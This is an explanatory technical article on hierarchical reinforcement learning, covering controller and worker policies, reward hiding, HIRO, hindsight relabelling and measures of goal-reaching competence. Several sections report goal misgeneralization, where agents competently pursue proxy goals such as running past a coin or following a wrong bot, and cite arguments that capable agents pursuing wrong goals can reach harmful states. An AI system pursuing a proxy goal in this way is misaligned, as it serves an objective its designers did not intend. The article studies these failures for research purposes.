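# Goal-conditioned workers in hierarchical agents, and what happens when the controller chooses the wrong goal

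## How a hierarchical agent divides goal choice from skill

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into levels that make decisions at different speeds. In the two-level version, a *controller* periodically picks a goal, and a *worker* tries to reach it through a series of movements. The literature also calls the controller a manager, planner, high-level policy or orchestrator, and the worker a low-level policy or executor.

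People build agents this way because long tasks are hard to learn one movement at a time. In their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) argue that a hierarchy helps an agent explore in long coherent stretches, trace a result back to the decision behind it, and reuse old skills on new tasks. But a division that fits the problem badly can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. For example, a robot that relies on a ready-made skill for opening doors may be unable to open a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle.

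Some current robot systems use this split. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Hi Robot, in which a vision-language model breaks an instruction into steps and passes them to a learned movement policy. Another system, π0.5, uses one model as both controller and worker. The model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements.

### A four-legged robot in a maze

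The running example comes from *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the HIRO algorithm. A simulated four-legged robot has to reach a target somewhere in a maze, which is a single corridor shaped like the symbol ⊃. The robot starts at (0, 0), and the corridor runs 16 units to the right, 16 units up, and 16 units back to the left, ending at (0, 16). The far end is only 16 units from the start in a straight line, but a wall lies between them, so the robot has to walk about 48 units to get there.

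The *state* is the information the agent has at a given moment, which here is the position and speed of the body and its joints, the time step, and the location of the target. An *action* is a set of torques, one for each joint. A *policy* is the rule, in practice a neural network, that maps states to actions. The *reward* at each step is the negative of the straight-line distance to the target, so it is higher when the agent is closer. Each attempt lasts 500 steps. The *training distribution* is the range of situations that occur in training. Here the maze is always the same and the target falls at random in a square that covers the whole maze, so a maze with different walls would lie outside the distribution.

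After each action the agent receives a reward and a new state, but it is not told which action would have been best in the long run. *Reinforcement Learning*, an older survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, calls this the most important difference from supervised learning, where the training data contain the right answers. It makes the maze hard to learn. If the target is at the far end, walking down the first leg of the corridor takes the robot from 16 units away to nearly 23, and the reward falls all the way. Nachum and colleagues found that a single policy made almost no progress on their tasks, while their two-level agent reached the far end of this maze about 99% of the time.

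In the two-level agent, the controller reads the state once every $c$ steps and outputs a *commanded goal*, which here is a displacement, such as six units further right with the limbs in a particular arrangement. The worker reads the state and the commanded goal at every step and outputs torques. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, is *goal-conditioned*, meaning that it chooses an action given both a state and a goal, so one network can pursue many goals depending on $g$. If $c$ were 10, the controller would make 50 decisions in an attempt and the worker 500. A single command can specify at most about ten units of movement in each direction, so the controller has to guide the robot around the bend in stages.

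The controller can also choose goals at variable rather than fixed intervals. In the more general scheme in Murphy's *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (2026), the worker also outputs a "done" signal. The goal stays the same until that signal fires, and then the controller draws a new one. Murphy describes goal selection and goal achievement as "related but distinct problems".

### Reward hiding

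The two levels usually learn from different rewards. Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), called the rule behind this *reward hiding*. A manager must reward its sub-manager for carrying out its commands, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. A sub-manager that reaches its assigned subgoal is rewarded even if the manager was mistaken to assign it, and one that misses the subgoal gets nothing even if its actions happen to accomplish the manager's task. The advantage is that the lower levels can become skilled early, before the system as a whole has succeeded at anything.

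Dayan and Hinton tried this on a 32 by 32 grid maze, which they divided into quarters, and those into quarters again, with a manager for each region. Managers could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search within the current region. A manager updated its estimates only when the levels below had obeyed its order, so it learned how useful each order was when carried out. The system learned more slowly at first than ordinary one-level learning, then overtook it. By the end it could also efficiently make large moves that were of no use for finding the current goal. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the low-level knowledge of how to get around the maze still applied, but the system kept searching in the old place until it slowly learned to stop.

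The same thing is visible in the arithmetic of the four-legged robot. The worker's reward is

$$r = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert,$$

the distance, with a minus sign, between where the commanded displacement would put the robot and where the robot actually is after its action. Take only the position on the floor, and suppose that the robot is at (4, 0) and the controller commands six units to the right. A step that brings the robot to (4.5, 0) earns the worker −5.5, where standing still would have earned −6. If the target is at (0, 16), the command is a good one, because the only route leads right. Now put the target at (0, 0), behind the robot. The command has become a mistake, and the step still earns the worker exactly −5.5. The target does not appear in the formula, and neither does the environment's reward. Training on this quantity makes the worker better at getting to wherever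 $g$ points, and nothing in it could make the worker better at reaching good goals than bad ones. (How evenly the skill spreads over goals is another matter, since it depends on which goals the worker gets to practise.)

Not every hierarchical agent strictly follows the rule that only the top level receives the environment's reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview with the same title as the older survey, describes this pure form. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) took what they call a softer approach, in which the worker maximizes a weighted sum of the environment's reward and a reward for following the controller. In Murphy's scheme, the lower level receives environmental reward as it goes, plus a penalty if it declares a goal finished when it is not. A worker with mixed rewards might learn to depart from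 a poor command. It might equally learn a bad habit of its own, in which case the controller may not be solely responsible for a wrong outcome. When judging such an agent, it helps to find out early which reward trained the worker.

Dayan and Hinton paired reward hiding with *information hiding*. Each manager sees the world only in as much detail as its own decisions require, and sub-managers do not know their manager's larger task. This shrinks the problem at each level. Dayan and Hinton conceded that a sub-manager that knew the larger task could sometimes do better by going around its manager.

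A hierarchical agent can hide the task's reward from its worker without hiding information about the task, and it can also withhold information when there is no reward to hide. Nachum and colleagues describe the maze worker's input as the whole state, including the target location, but the worker's reward gives it no reason to use that location. In *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), one general-purpose vision-language model acts as both planner and executor of a robot system under different prompts. The model isn't trained for the task, so there is no reward to hide, but the executor receives only one subgoal at a time, with a criterion for success, camera images and the robot's measurements. If the planner writes "pick up the red cup" when the user asked for the blue one, nothing in the executor's input would show the error.

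### Two ways to fail in a new situation

An agent that did well in training can fail elsewhere because it lacks skill. This is a *capability failure*, as when a robot stumbles, gets stuck or moves aimlessly. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a case where the training reward was correct, but the agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably while appearing to optimize a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, since otherwise the failure is one of capability.

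Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that it could follow. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they kept the view normal but replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around every obstacle and was repeatedly penalised.

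If the designers had always put the target at the far end of the maze, "go to the target" and "go to the far end" would have earned the same reward on every training attempt, and the controller could have learned either. The far end would be a *proxy goal*, one that coincides with the intended goal in training but can differ from it elsewhere. (In Langosco and colleagues' best-known case, a video-game agent learned to run to the end of the level, past the coin it was meant to collect.) If the designers then moved the target to the first corner, at (16, 0), a controller that had learned the proxy would send the robot past it and around to (0, 16). The robot would finish almost 23 units from the target, farther away than the 16 units at which it started.

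Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can arise only if training is varied enough to produce robust skills and a proxy tracks the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. A well-trained goal-conditioned worker largely meets the skill condition by design, so the remaining question is whether the controller has learned to pursue a proxy. The doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws much the same distinction for agents that plan with explicit targets. It treats capability as competence at carrying out targets and goal generalization as the validity of the targets.

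The match is loose in one respect. Both definitions describe the behaviour of a whole agent, and Shah and colleagues say that theirs does not require a goal to be represented anywhere inside it. But a commanded goal is an explicit output that an engineer can log, and it is only an intermediate step. In the maze, the proxy is "the far end", and the agent can head there without any single command naming that place.

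### Three kinds of bad command

A commanded goal is *infeasible* if the worker cannot reach it from the current state. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) defines a target as feasible within $\tau$ steps if the probability of reaching it in that time is above zero. Some targets are infeasible for any $\tau$ and from any starting state because they are not states of the environment, such as the point (0, 8) in the maze, which lies inside the wall. Others are real states that the agent can no longer reach. Zhao and colleagues built a small game in which the agent must collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster, and can drop neither. Once the agent holds the sword, it cannot reach any state without the sword, yet a planner may still propose one. In the maze, the distance reward still favours getting as near as possible to an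 infeasible goal, so a trained worker would probably press the robot against the wall instead of stopping. The failure is visible because the goal stays unreached.

A command can also be *reachable but useless*. For example, the controller might send the robot six units right, then six left, then right again. The worker succeeds each time, but the robot makes no progress. One such command is weak evidence of a bad controller, because designers sometimes include them deliberately. Vezhnevets and colleagues had their controller occasionally emit a random goal to encourage exploration.

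The remaining kind of command is *reachable and serves a proxy goal*. The controller in the altered maze, with the target at the first corner, issues commands of this kind, which are hard to recognize individually. Until the robot reaches the corner, every command is the one a good controller would have given. After that, the commands differ from a good controller's but are as orderly and reachable as before. From here on, *wrong goals* refers to both useless and proxy-serving commands, which the worker can reach but which do not serve what the designers intended.

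A feasibility test will not detect wrong goals that the worker can reach. Zhao and colleagues distinguish feasibility from merit, which they define as the reward collected on the way to the target plus the discounted value of the state where the attempt ends. In practice, that value is a learned estimate. If the estimate has learned a proxy for the true objective, the far end of the corridor scores well on both feasibility and merit.

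### When the worker is good and the choice is bad

Suppose the worker can reach any point in the maze, but the controller chooses the wrong goal in a situation that training did not cover. What would happen, and how could anyone detect it?

The closest published argument about the consequences concerns a slightly different agent. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world changes and one of reward. A better model of the world should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A worker is not a world model, but it has a similar relation to the controller's choices, and further training of the maze worker would get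 the robot past its target sooner. Langosco and colleagues go further and suggest that goal misgeneralization may be the more dangerous failure, since a capable agent can reach arbitrarily bad states while an incompetent one risks only accidents. How far that holds for a particular agent depends on what its worker can reach and how much harm the wrong goals would do.

Under strict reward hiding, the worker's own record can't show whether the controller chose the wrong goal, because the worker reaches the goal it was given whether that goal was right or wrong, provided it executes well. The environment's reward would show the difference, but outside training there may be nobody computing it. Replacing one of the levels can tell more. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of hierarchical planning, replaced the upper level's subgoals with true future states from recorded data on a simulated pushing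 task. The unchanged lower level then succeeded 73.3% of the time, which suggested that the generated subgoals were the main source of failure.

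## Training a worker to reach any commanded goal

The maze worker has to turn any displacement the controller sends into a sensible series of torques. Nobody can train it on every combination of state and goal, and early in training it will miss most of its goals. Researchers worked out the classic answers to both problems between 2015 and 2018. Newer methods scale much further, but they still give one network the goal as an input and train it by treating states the agent happened to reach as goals.

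### One value function for many goals

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a *value function*, an estimate of the total reward still to come. One version, $Q(s, a)$, estimates this total for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. The algorithm multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. An agent with an accurate $Q$ can act well by taking the action with the highest value.

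An ordinary $Q$ fits a single task, and if the target moves, its values are wrong. Engineers could learn a separate function for each goal, but then nothing learned about reaching (6, 0) would help with (6, 1), although the two call for nearly the same walk. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, made the goal an input instead:

$$Q(s, a, g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_g(t+k) \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right].$$

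Here $r_g(t+k)$ is the reward at step $t+k$ under goal $g$, and the agent acts as well as possible for $g$ after its first action. In the simplest case the reward is 1 for entering the goal state, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and lands in $s'$, the learning rule moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a better one:

$$Q(s, a, g) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s, a, g) + \eta\left[r_g + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', g)\right].$$

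The same action would have moved the body from $s$ to $s'$ whichever goal the agent was pursuing, so one recorded step can update the values for any number of goals. Torques vary continuously, so a robot can't try every action to find the best one. The worker is therefore a second network, the policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which learns to output actions with high $Q$ values.

Such a function can work for goals it was not trained on. Its values can be arranged in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. Neighbouring columns are similar, so a short list of numbers for each row and each column is enough to rebuild most of the table. Schaul and colleagues used one sub-network to turn a state into such a list, a second to do the same for a goal, and a simple product to combine the two. For a new goal, the second sub-network produces the list needed to calculate a whole column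 of values, without any practice on that goal.

In experiments by Schaul and colleagues, the method worked fairly well for new goals that lay between practised ones, but only weakly for goals beyond them. In a small grid world with deadly lava squares, they trained the network on a random half of the goals, and it produced useful behaviour on the other half. In a maze of four rooms, they trained it on goals in three rooms and tested it on goals in the fourth, where the policy scored 24% on a scale where random movement scores 0 and perfect behaviour 100%. Even that score relied on training data that included states from the fourth room, and on a network that described states and goals with the same features.

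In both tests the network had correct values to copy. When it learned from experience instead, using the update rule above, it still generalised well after training on about a quarter of the possible state-goal pairs, though its behaviour was not perfect.

### Learning from attempts that missed

A universal value function still needs informative rewards. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, it almost never receives a reward early in training. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until the row matches a random target. With more than 40 bits, it will practically never reach the target by chance, so every step it records has the same reward of −1. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, but adding hindsight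 experience replay raised that to 50.

The method records what an attempt did achieve and trains on that as well:

1. Draw a goal $g$ and a starting state, and let the policy act, with some random noise, until the attempt ends.
2. Store every step together with $g$ and the reward it earned under $g$.
3. Pick one or more substitute goals from the states that the agent reached. Store every step again with each substitute $g'$, and recompute the reward under $g'$.
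4. Train the networks on random samples of the stored steps, then go back to the beginning.

The third of these is *hindsight relabelling*. It requires an *off-policy* learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions that another policy took, or that the same policy took while pursuing another goal.

The designer has to choose which states to use as substitute goals. The "final" strategy uses the last state of the attempt. For each step, the "future" strategy draws $k$ random states from those that came later in the same attempt. Suppose the maze robot is given the goal (6, 0) and takes three very long steps, from (0, 0) to (2, 0), then (3, 1), then (3, 3), where time runs out. The reward is 0 if the step ends at the goal and −1 otherwise. The last column shows one possible draw for "future" with $k = 1$.

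| Step | Original goal (6, 0) | "Final" | "Future" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (2, 0) | −1 | −1 for goal (3, 3) | −1 for goal (3, 1) |
| (2, 0) → (3, 1) | −1 | −1 for goal (3, 3) | 0 for goal (3, 1) |
| (3, 1) → (3, 3) | −1 | 0 for goal (3, 3) | 0 for goal (3, 3) |

Andrychowicz and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.98$. If the robot can stand still at a goal, so that the value there is 0, the last step in the "final" column has a value of 0, the one before it $-1 + 0.98 \times 0 = -1$, and the first $-1 + 0.98 \times (-1) = -1.98$. The network has learned that these movements lead to (3, 3) and roughly how long they take. Under the original goal, where every reward so far has been −1, all the values sink towards $-1/(1 - 0.98) = -50$, so they provide no basis for choosing between actions. But (3, 3) is closer to (6, 0) than the start was, and an agent that can reach (3, 3) has a better chance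 of reaching (6, 0) by accident.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box to a spot on a table, sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The standard algorithm alone solved none of them. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress, but only on sliding. Hindsight relabelling solved all three tasks almost perfectly, although half of the training attempts at lifting started with the box already in the gripper. The "future" strategy with $k$ of 4 or 8 did best, and no other strategy came close to solving the sliding task. Larger values of $k$ hurt performance because they left too few stored steps with the original goals.

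The arm learned faster when it practised many goals, even if the designers cared about only one. When they moved the lifting policy to a real arm, it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained it with small random errors in the positions it received, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

The method assumes that every state satisfies some goal, and it does not check whether that goal is worth reaching. If the arm knocks the box into an awkward corner, the record becomes a successful example of putting the box in that corner. Learning from every outcome makes the method efficient, and a designer who wants a versatile worker will welcome most of what it learns. But the worker also gains some skill at reaching outcomes that nobody wants, and it will use that skill if the controller commands one of them. A designer could delete known kinds of bad substitute goals before training, but someone would have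 to list them first.

### HIRO: commands as changes of state

The arm had no controller, since the experimenters drew its goals at random. In HIRO, a worker and a controller learn at the same time. A command such as "four units to the right" lasts for $c$ steps, so it has to shrink as the robot moves, or it would mean a new place at every step. Nachum and colleagues therefore update it with a fixed rule,

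$$h(s, g, s') = s + g - s',$$

which keeps the intended destination $s + g$ where it was. Take only the floor position again. The robot stands at $s = (0, 0)$ with the command $g = (4, 0)$, and one action takes it to $s' = (1, 0.5)$. The new command is

$$(0, 0) + (4, 0) - (1, 0.5) = (3, -0.5),$$

meaning three units further right and half a unit back down. The worker's reward is the length of this same vector with a minus sign, $-\sqrt{3^2 + 0.5^2} \approx -3.04$. If the next action takes the robot to (2.5, 0.2), the command becomes (1.5, −0.2) and the reward rises to about −1.51.

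This reward gives the worker feedback at every step on whether it is getting closer, unlike the arm's reward of −1 or 0. Andrychowicz and colleagues had tried distance-based rewards on their arm, and every version failed on all three tasks. Sometimes the arm learned not to touch the box. Distance-based rewards probably work better in HIRO because its goals describe the robot's own body, which nearly every action moves, while the arm's goals described an object that stays still until the arm touches it.

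Training both levels together makes the controller's past experience unreliable, because the worker keeps changing. Suppose that early in training the controller commanded (4, 0), the poorly trained worker ended up at (1, 3), and the environment gave some reward $R$. A thousand attempts later, the worker would carry out the same command correctly. The old record still pairs the command (4, 0) with arrival at (1, 3), so a controller that learns from it will learn the wrong effect for that command.

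Nachum and colleagues keep the old record but rewrite the command in it. They look for the command that would make today's worker most likely to repeat the recorded actions, and they consider ten candidates. One is the original command, (4, 0). Another is the displacement that actually occurred, (1, 3). The other eight are random draws from a bell curve centred on that displacement. For each candidate $\tilde g$, the algorithm goes through the recorded steps, updates the candidate with $h$ as it goes, and adds up the squared differences between the recorded actions and those that the current worker would take:

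$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the current worker without its exploration noise. The candidate with the smallest total replaces the old command, and the controller trains on the corrected record.

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on four tasks with the same four-legged body. The table gives the performance of HIRO's best policy within ten million steps, averaged over ten training runs, next to the best result among the methods they compared it with.

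| Task | What the robot has to do | HIRO | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather | Collect apples and avoid bombs (score: apples minus bombs) | 3.02 | 1.92 |
| Maze | Walk round the ⊃-shaped corridor | 99% | 16% |
| Push | Go round a block and push it aside, since walking straight ahead pushes it into the way | 92% | 56% |
| Fall | Push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it | 66% | 7% |

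On the last three tasks, success means ending within five units of the target, a loose standard in a corridor eight units wide. The agent still did quite well without the correction for old commands, but it did clearly worse on Push and Fall than it did with the correction.

### Relabelling a goal and relabelling a decision

Hindsight replay and HIRO's correction are easy to confuse because both rewrite goals in old records. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and Saenko, 2018) uses both in one agent and calls them *goal replay* and *action replay*. It illustrates them with a row of five squares, where the agent has to get from square 1 to square 5. The controller commands square 5 straight away, but the worker has only two moves per command and gets to square 3.

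Goal replay trains the worker. It changes the recorded command to square 3 and recomputes the reward, so the two moves count as a success. Action replay trains the controller, whose actions are the commands it gives. It changes the recorded command from square 5 to square 3, where the worker ended up, and leaves the controller's task unchanged. The controller can then learn how useful choosing square 3 is for reaching square 5, even before the worker is good at following commands.

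HIRO's correction is similar to action replay, but it searches for a command that fits the current worker, while Levy and colleagues insert the state reached. HIRO also leaves the environment's reward $R$ unchanged in the record. A controller decision that led somewhere bad therefore still counts as bad after the rewriting, whereas relabelling the worker's goal turns any miss into a success. When an agent is said to "use relabelling", it matters which level's records change, because only relabelling the worker's own goals teaches it to reach arbitrary outcomes.

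HIRO does not normally relabel the worker's goals. Nachum and colleagues tried relabelling them with randomly drawn goals, and found that training sped up at first but levelled off early. They guessed that this was because the worker now had to satisfy almost any conceivable goal, instead of only those the controller sends. We can't conclude much about the "future" strategy from this result, because Andrychowicz and colleagues had also found random substitutes to be the weakest choice.

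Levy and colleagues add one more kind of record, which comes from testing the controller's commands. Their agent occasionally switches off the exploration noise during a command, and if the worker misses the goal, the controller receives a penalty for that command. This steers the controller away from infeasible commands, but not from wrong goals that the worker can reach.

### Whether the worker sees the task reward

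HIRO's worker follows the rule of reward hiding, and the worker in the FeUdal Networks of Vezhnevets and colleagues does not. The FeUdal controller commands a direction in a space of features that the network itself has learned. The worker's goal reward is the average, over the last $c$ steps, of how well the agent's movement in that space lines up with the commands, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one. The weighted sum that the worker maximizes is

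$$R + \alpha R^{I},$$

where $R$ is the total task reward, $R^{I}$ the total goal reward and $\alpha$ a weight, which Vezhnevets and colleagues drew at random between 0 and 1.

A FeUdal worker is trained on the task reward plus $\alpha$ times the goal reward, so it can learn to disobey a bad command. Suppose that obeying a command would earn the worker a goal reward of 1 and no task reward, and that ignoring it would earn a task reward of 1 and no goal reward. Obeying is worth $\alpha$ and ignoring is worth 1, so training pushes the worker to disobey for any $\alpha$ below 1. A HIRO worker in the same position gains only by obeying, because it is trained on the goal reward alone.

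This gives only limited protection against the controller's mistakes, because the task reward shapes the worker only during training. In a new situation, the worker relies on what earned reward before. If pursuing a proxy goal earned reward in training, the worker may have learned the same proxy as the controller, and both will then pursue the wrong goal.

Performance also favors the mixed reward. When Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the worker on the goal reward alone, the agent did worse at Atari games than the full version, although better than the other altered versions they tried. The best mix differed from game to game. HIRO's much higher scores on the four-legged tasks don't settle which reward is better, because Nachum and colleagues didn't compare it with the original FeUdal Networks. They had no official code, so they rebuilt three of its features inside their own system, and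 they don't list the mixed reward among them.

Recent work still treats a worker that simply obeys the controller as a weakness. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) argues that when the controller of a typical two-level agent picks a bad subgoal, the worker "blindly executes" towards it without regard for the final goal. It also argues that training the two levels with separate objectives stops corrective signals from passing between them.

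### How far goal-reaching policies now scale

By 2025 the methods above had become baselines for newer ones. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained goal-reaching policies with networks of up to 1,024 layers, where most work in the field had used two to five. They used an algorithm called *contrastive reinforcement learning*. Given a state and an action from one attempt, the network learns to distinguish a later state in that attempt from states in other attempts. The policy then learns to choose actions for which the network scores the commanded goal as a likely later state. The network still encodes goals separately, as Schaul and colleagues did, and later states serve as goals, as in the "future" strategy.

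The score in these experiments is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal. Increasing the network's depth from 4 to 64 layers raised the score from 61 to 441 for a four-legged robot in a large maze, and from about 13 to 649 for a humanoid on open ground. Progress often came in jumps. The humanoid fell or threw itself at the target with 4 layers and walked there with 16. In another maze, a network with 256 layers learned to vault over a wall that was in the way. The training objective concerned only reaching the goal, so it did not rule out vaulting.

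Wang and colleagues found that two older standard methods with hindsight relabelling gained nothing from networks deeper than four layers. One was TD3, which HIRO also uses at both levels, so a deeper network alone would probably not improve HIRO much.

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate how many steps will pass before the agent reaches a goal. With 32 layers, it beat the 64-layer contrastive networks on 7 of 12 tasks. It scored about 800 out of 1,000 in every standard maze for the four-legged robot, which is close to the maximum because the robot needs around 200 steps to cross a maze. In a version of the largest maze four times as big in each direction, the new method still succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the contrastive method less than 30%.

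They also showed that reaching a goal and staying there are separate skills. When training rewarded only a quick arrival, the humanoid touched its goal on every attempt, but it lunged at full speed, fell over and spent almost no time there. It learned to slow down and balance once training required it to match the goal for 32 steps in a row. An engineer who reports a "100% success rate" for a worker should say which skill it measures.

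Progress is slower when the agent learns *offline*, from a fixed set of recordings without any practice. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested four standard methods on hard simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion recorded steps. None solved all four tasks, and none made headway on rearranging eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below full success, however much data the methods received. Errors in the value estimates build up over long tasks because each estimate depends on the next. Methods that shortened this chain, for instance by having one level pick subgoals and another pursue them, scaled much better. This is a reason to expect hierarchical agents to stay in use even as single policies improve.

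All these results come from simulation, and the experimenters set the final goals. In a hierarchical agent, they mean that one command can now send the worker much farther. HIRO's controller worked in stages of about ten units, while the newer policies can cross an entire maze on one command, even if the controller has chosen the wrong goal.

### The goals in training limit the skill

An engineer may want a worker with *goal-agnostic competence*, the ability to reach any goal in a stated set about equally well, whether or not reaching it is desirable. The set must be stated because no training method produces skill at every goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues drew the box's target positions from a 30 cm square on the table and, for lifting, from heights of 10 to 45 cm, so their success rates apply to those ranges.

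Relabelling adds every state that the agent reached to the training goals, but no others. The policy of Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues failed on the harder of two cube-pushing tasks because the arm rarely touched the cube during exploration. Nearly every substitute goal therefore amounted to leaving the cube where it was, and the policy learned to do that.

Bigger networks loosen the limit somewhat. Wang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in a small maze on goals no more than 3 units from its starting point, then tested it on goals up to 6 units away round a wall. A network with 4 layers reached only the nearest goal, 4 units away. One with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest, apparently by joining short trips that it had practised. But a deep network trained on data that a shallow one had collected did as badly as a shallow learner, because the data covered too little of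 the maze. Park and colleagues removed test goals that might lie outside their data, so their results do not measure performance on unfamiliar goals.

HIRO's worker practises a narrower range of goals than any of these, because the controller chooses them. Every attempt in the maze starts at (0, 0), so once the controller is competent, most of its commands on the first leg of the corridor point right. The worker therefore practises walking right there much more than walking back. Nachum and colleagues saw a sign of this specialization when they trained the worker on random goals first and then froze it. The agent did worse on the three navigation tasks, which they attributed to the different movements that each stage of the route requires.

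This affects which wrong goals the worker is likely to carry out well. A controller that has learned to head for the far end of the corridor gives commands the worker has practised thousands of times in the same places. If the controller instead ordered a retreat down the first leg, the robot might well stumble. A worker trained with hindsight relabelling would be able to reach a wider range of goals, including some that no sensible controller ever chose. The engineer needs to know which goals the worker practised, and from which states, before relying on its skill or worrying about it.

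## Testing whether the worker follows every goal it is given

In discussing wrong goals, we have assumed so far that the worker goes where the controller sends it. The maze worker's reward encourages this but doesn't guarantee that the worker learned to do it. Anyone building or evaluating a hierarchical agent therefore has to measure how well its worker follows commands, including those it rarely received in training.

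### A definition of competence across goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a definition that can serve as a yardstick. In their framework a goal is a condition on what happens, such as "eventually reach the first corner". Goals can form a sequence ("reach the first corner, then the second") or a choice ("reach the first corner or go back to the start"). The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. A policy $\pi$ is a *bounded goal-conditioned agent* if, for every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$,

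$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \mid \pi').$$

Here $\Pr(\psi \mid \pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ achieves $\psi$, and the maximum is over all possible policies. If the best possible policy reaches a narrow ledge in 50% of attempts and $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent has to reach it in at least 45%.

The worker is compared with the best possible policy, so infeasible goals don't count against it. No policy can reach a point inside the maze wall, for example, so the requirement there is zero. But the condition applies to each goal separately, so if the worker always fails at one goal that another policy could reach, $\delta$ is 1, however good the worker is at everything else. The formula contains no term for whether a goal is worth reaching, so it is a precise version of goal-agnostic competence.

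An engineer rarely knows the best possible success rate for a goal, but the success rate of a specialist policy trained only for that goal is a reasonable substitute. It also helps to report the success rate on the worst goal in the sample alongside the average, because a good average can hide a goal the worker never reaches.

### What a competent worker has to know

Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of such an agent determines a model of its environment. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

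$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate is within about 0.063 of the truth for goals of depth 51 and about 0.032 for depth 201. An agent that handles longer sequences or fails less often must contain a more accurate model.

The proof gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. For example, in a grid version of the maze, a step to the right succeeds with an unknown probability. The agent can start with action A and then attempt the step ten times, succeeding at most $k$ times, or start with action B and then succeed more than $k$ times in ten attempts. Its first action shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely. If the true probability is 0.9, the chance of more than 8 successes is 74% and the chance of at most 9 is 65%. A perfect agent therefore starts with B when $k$ is 8 and with A when $k$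 is 9, and from this switch we can estimate that the unknown probability is about 0.9.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions, in which every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities never change. A robot that can fall over and never get up violates the reachability condition. The agent must also see the full state and never choose actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements on the agent, although its result for random policies requires $\delta$ below one half. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

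Purely short-sighted agents are an exception. If every goal must be met immediately after the first action, even an optimal policy may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved this by constructing a policy that is optimal whatever those probabilities are. The general bound also gives no information at depth 1, because $n - 1$ is then zero. HIRO's worker receives one displacement at a time and takes several steps to reach it, so neither this result nor the general theorem establishes what it must have learned about its environment. The theorem fits better with a worker that accepts whole instructions, such as "put the apple on the tray and then the banana".

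If a worker meets the definition, its skill carries over to bad goals because, by the theorem, its policy contains information about how the environment responds to actions, and that information isn't specific to any goal. As Richens and colleagues point out, an accurate world model is enough in principle to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective. A designer therefore can't expect to remove a worker's ability to reach harmful states without affecting the rest of its broad competence.

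Under the theorem, an agent that is competent at every goal must have a model of its environment, but the converse doesn't hold. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and extracted models from them that were accurate on average, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. So evidence that a worker has an accurate model of its environment doesn't show that it will do what the controller commands.

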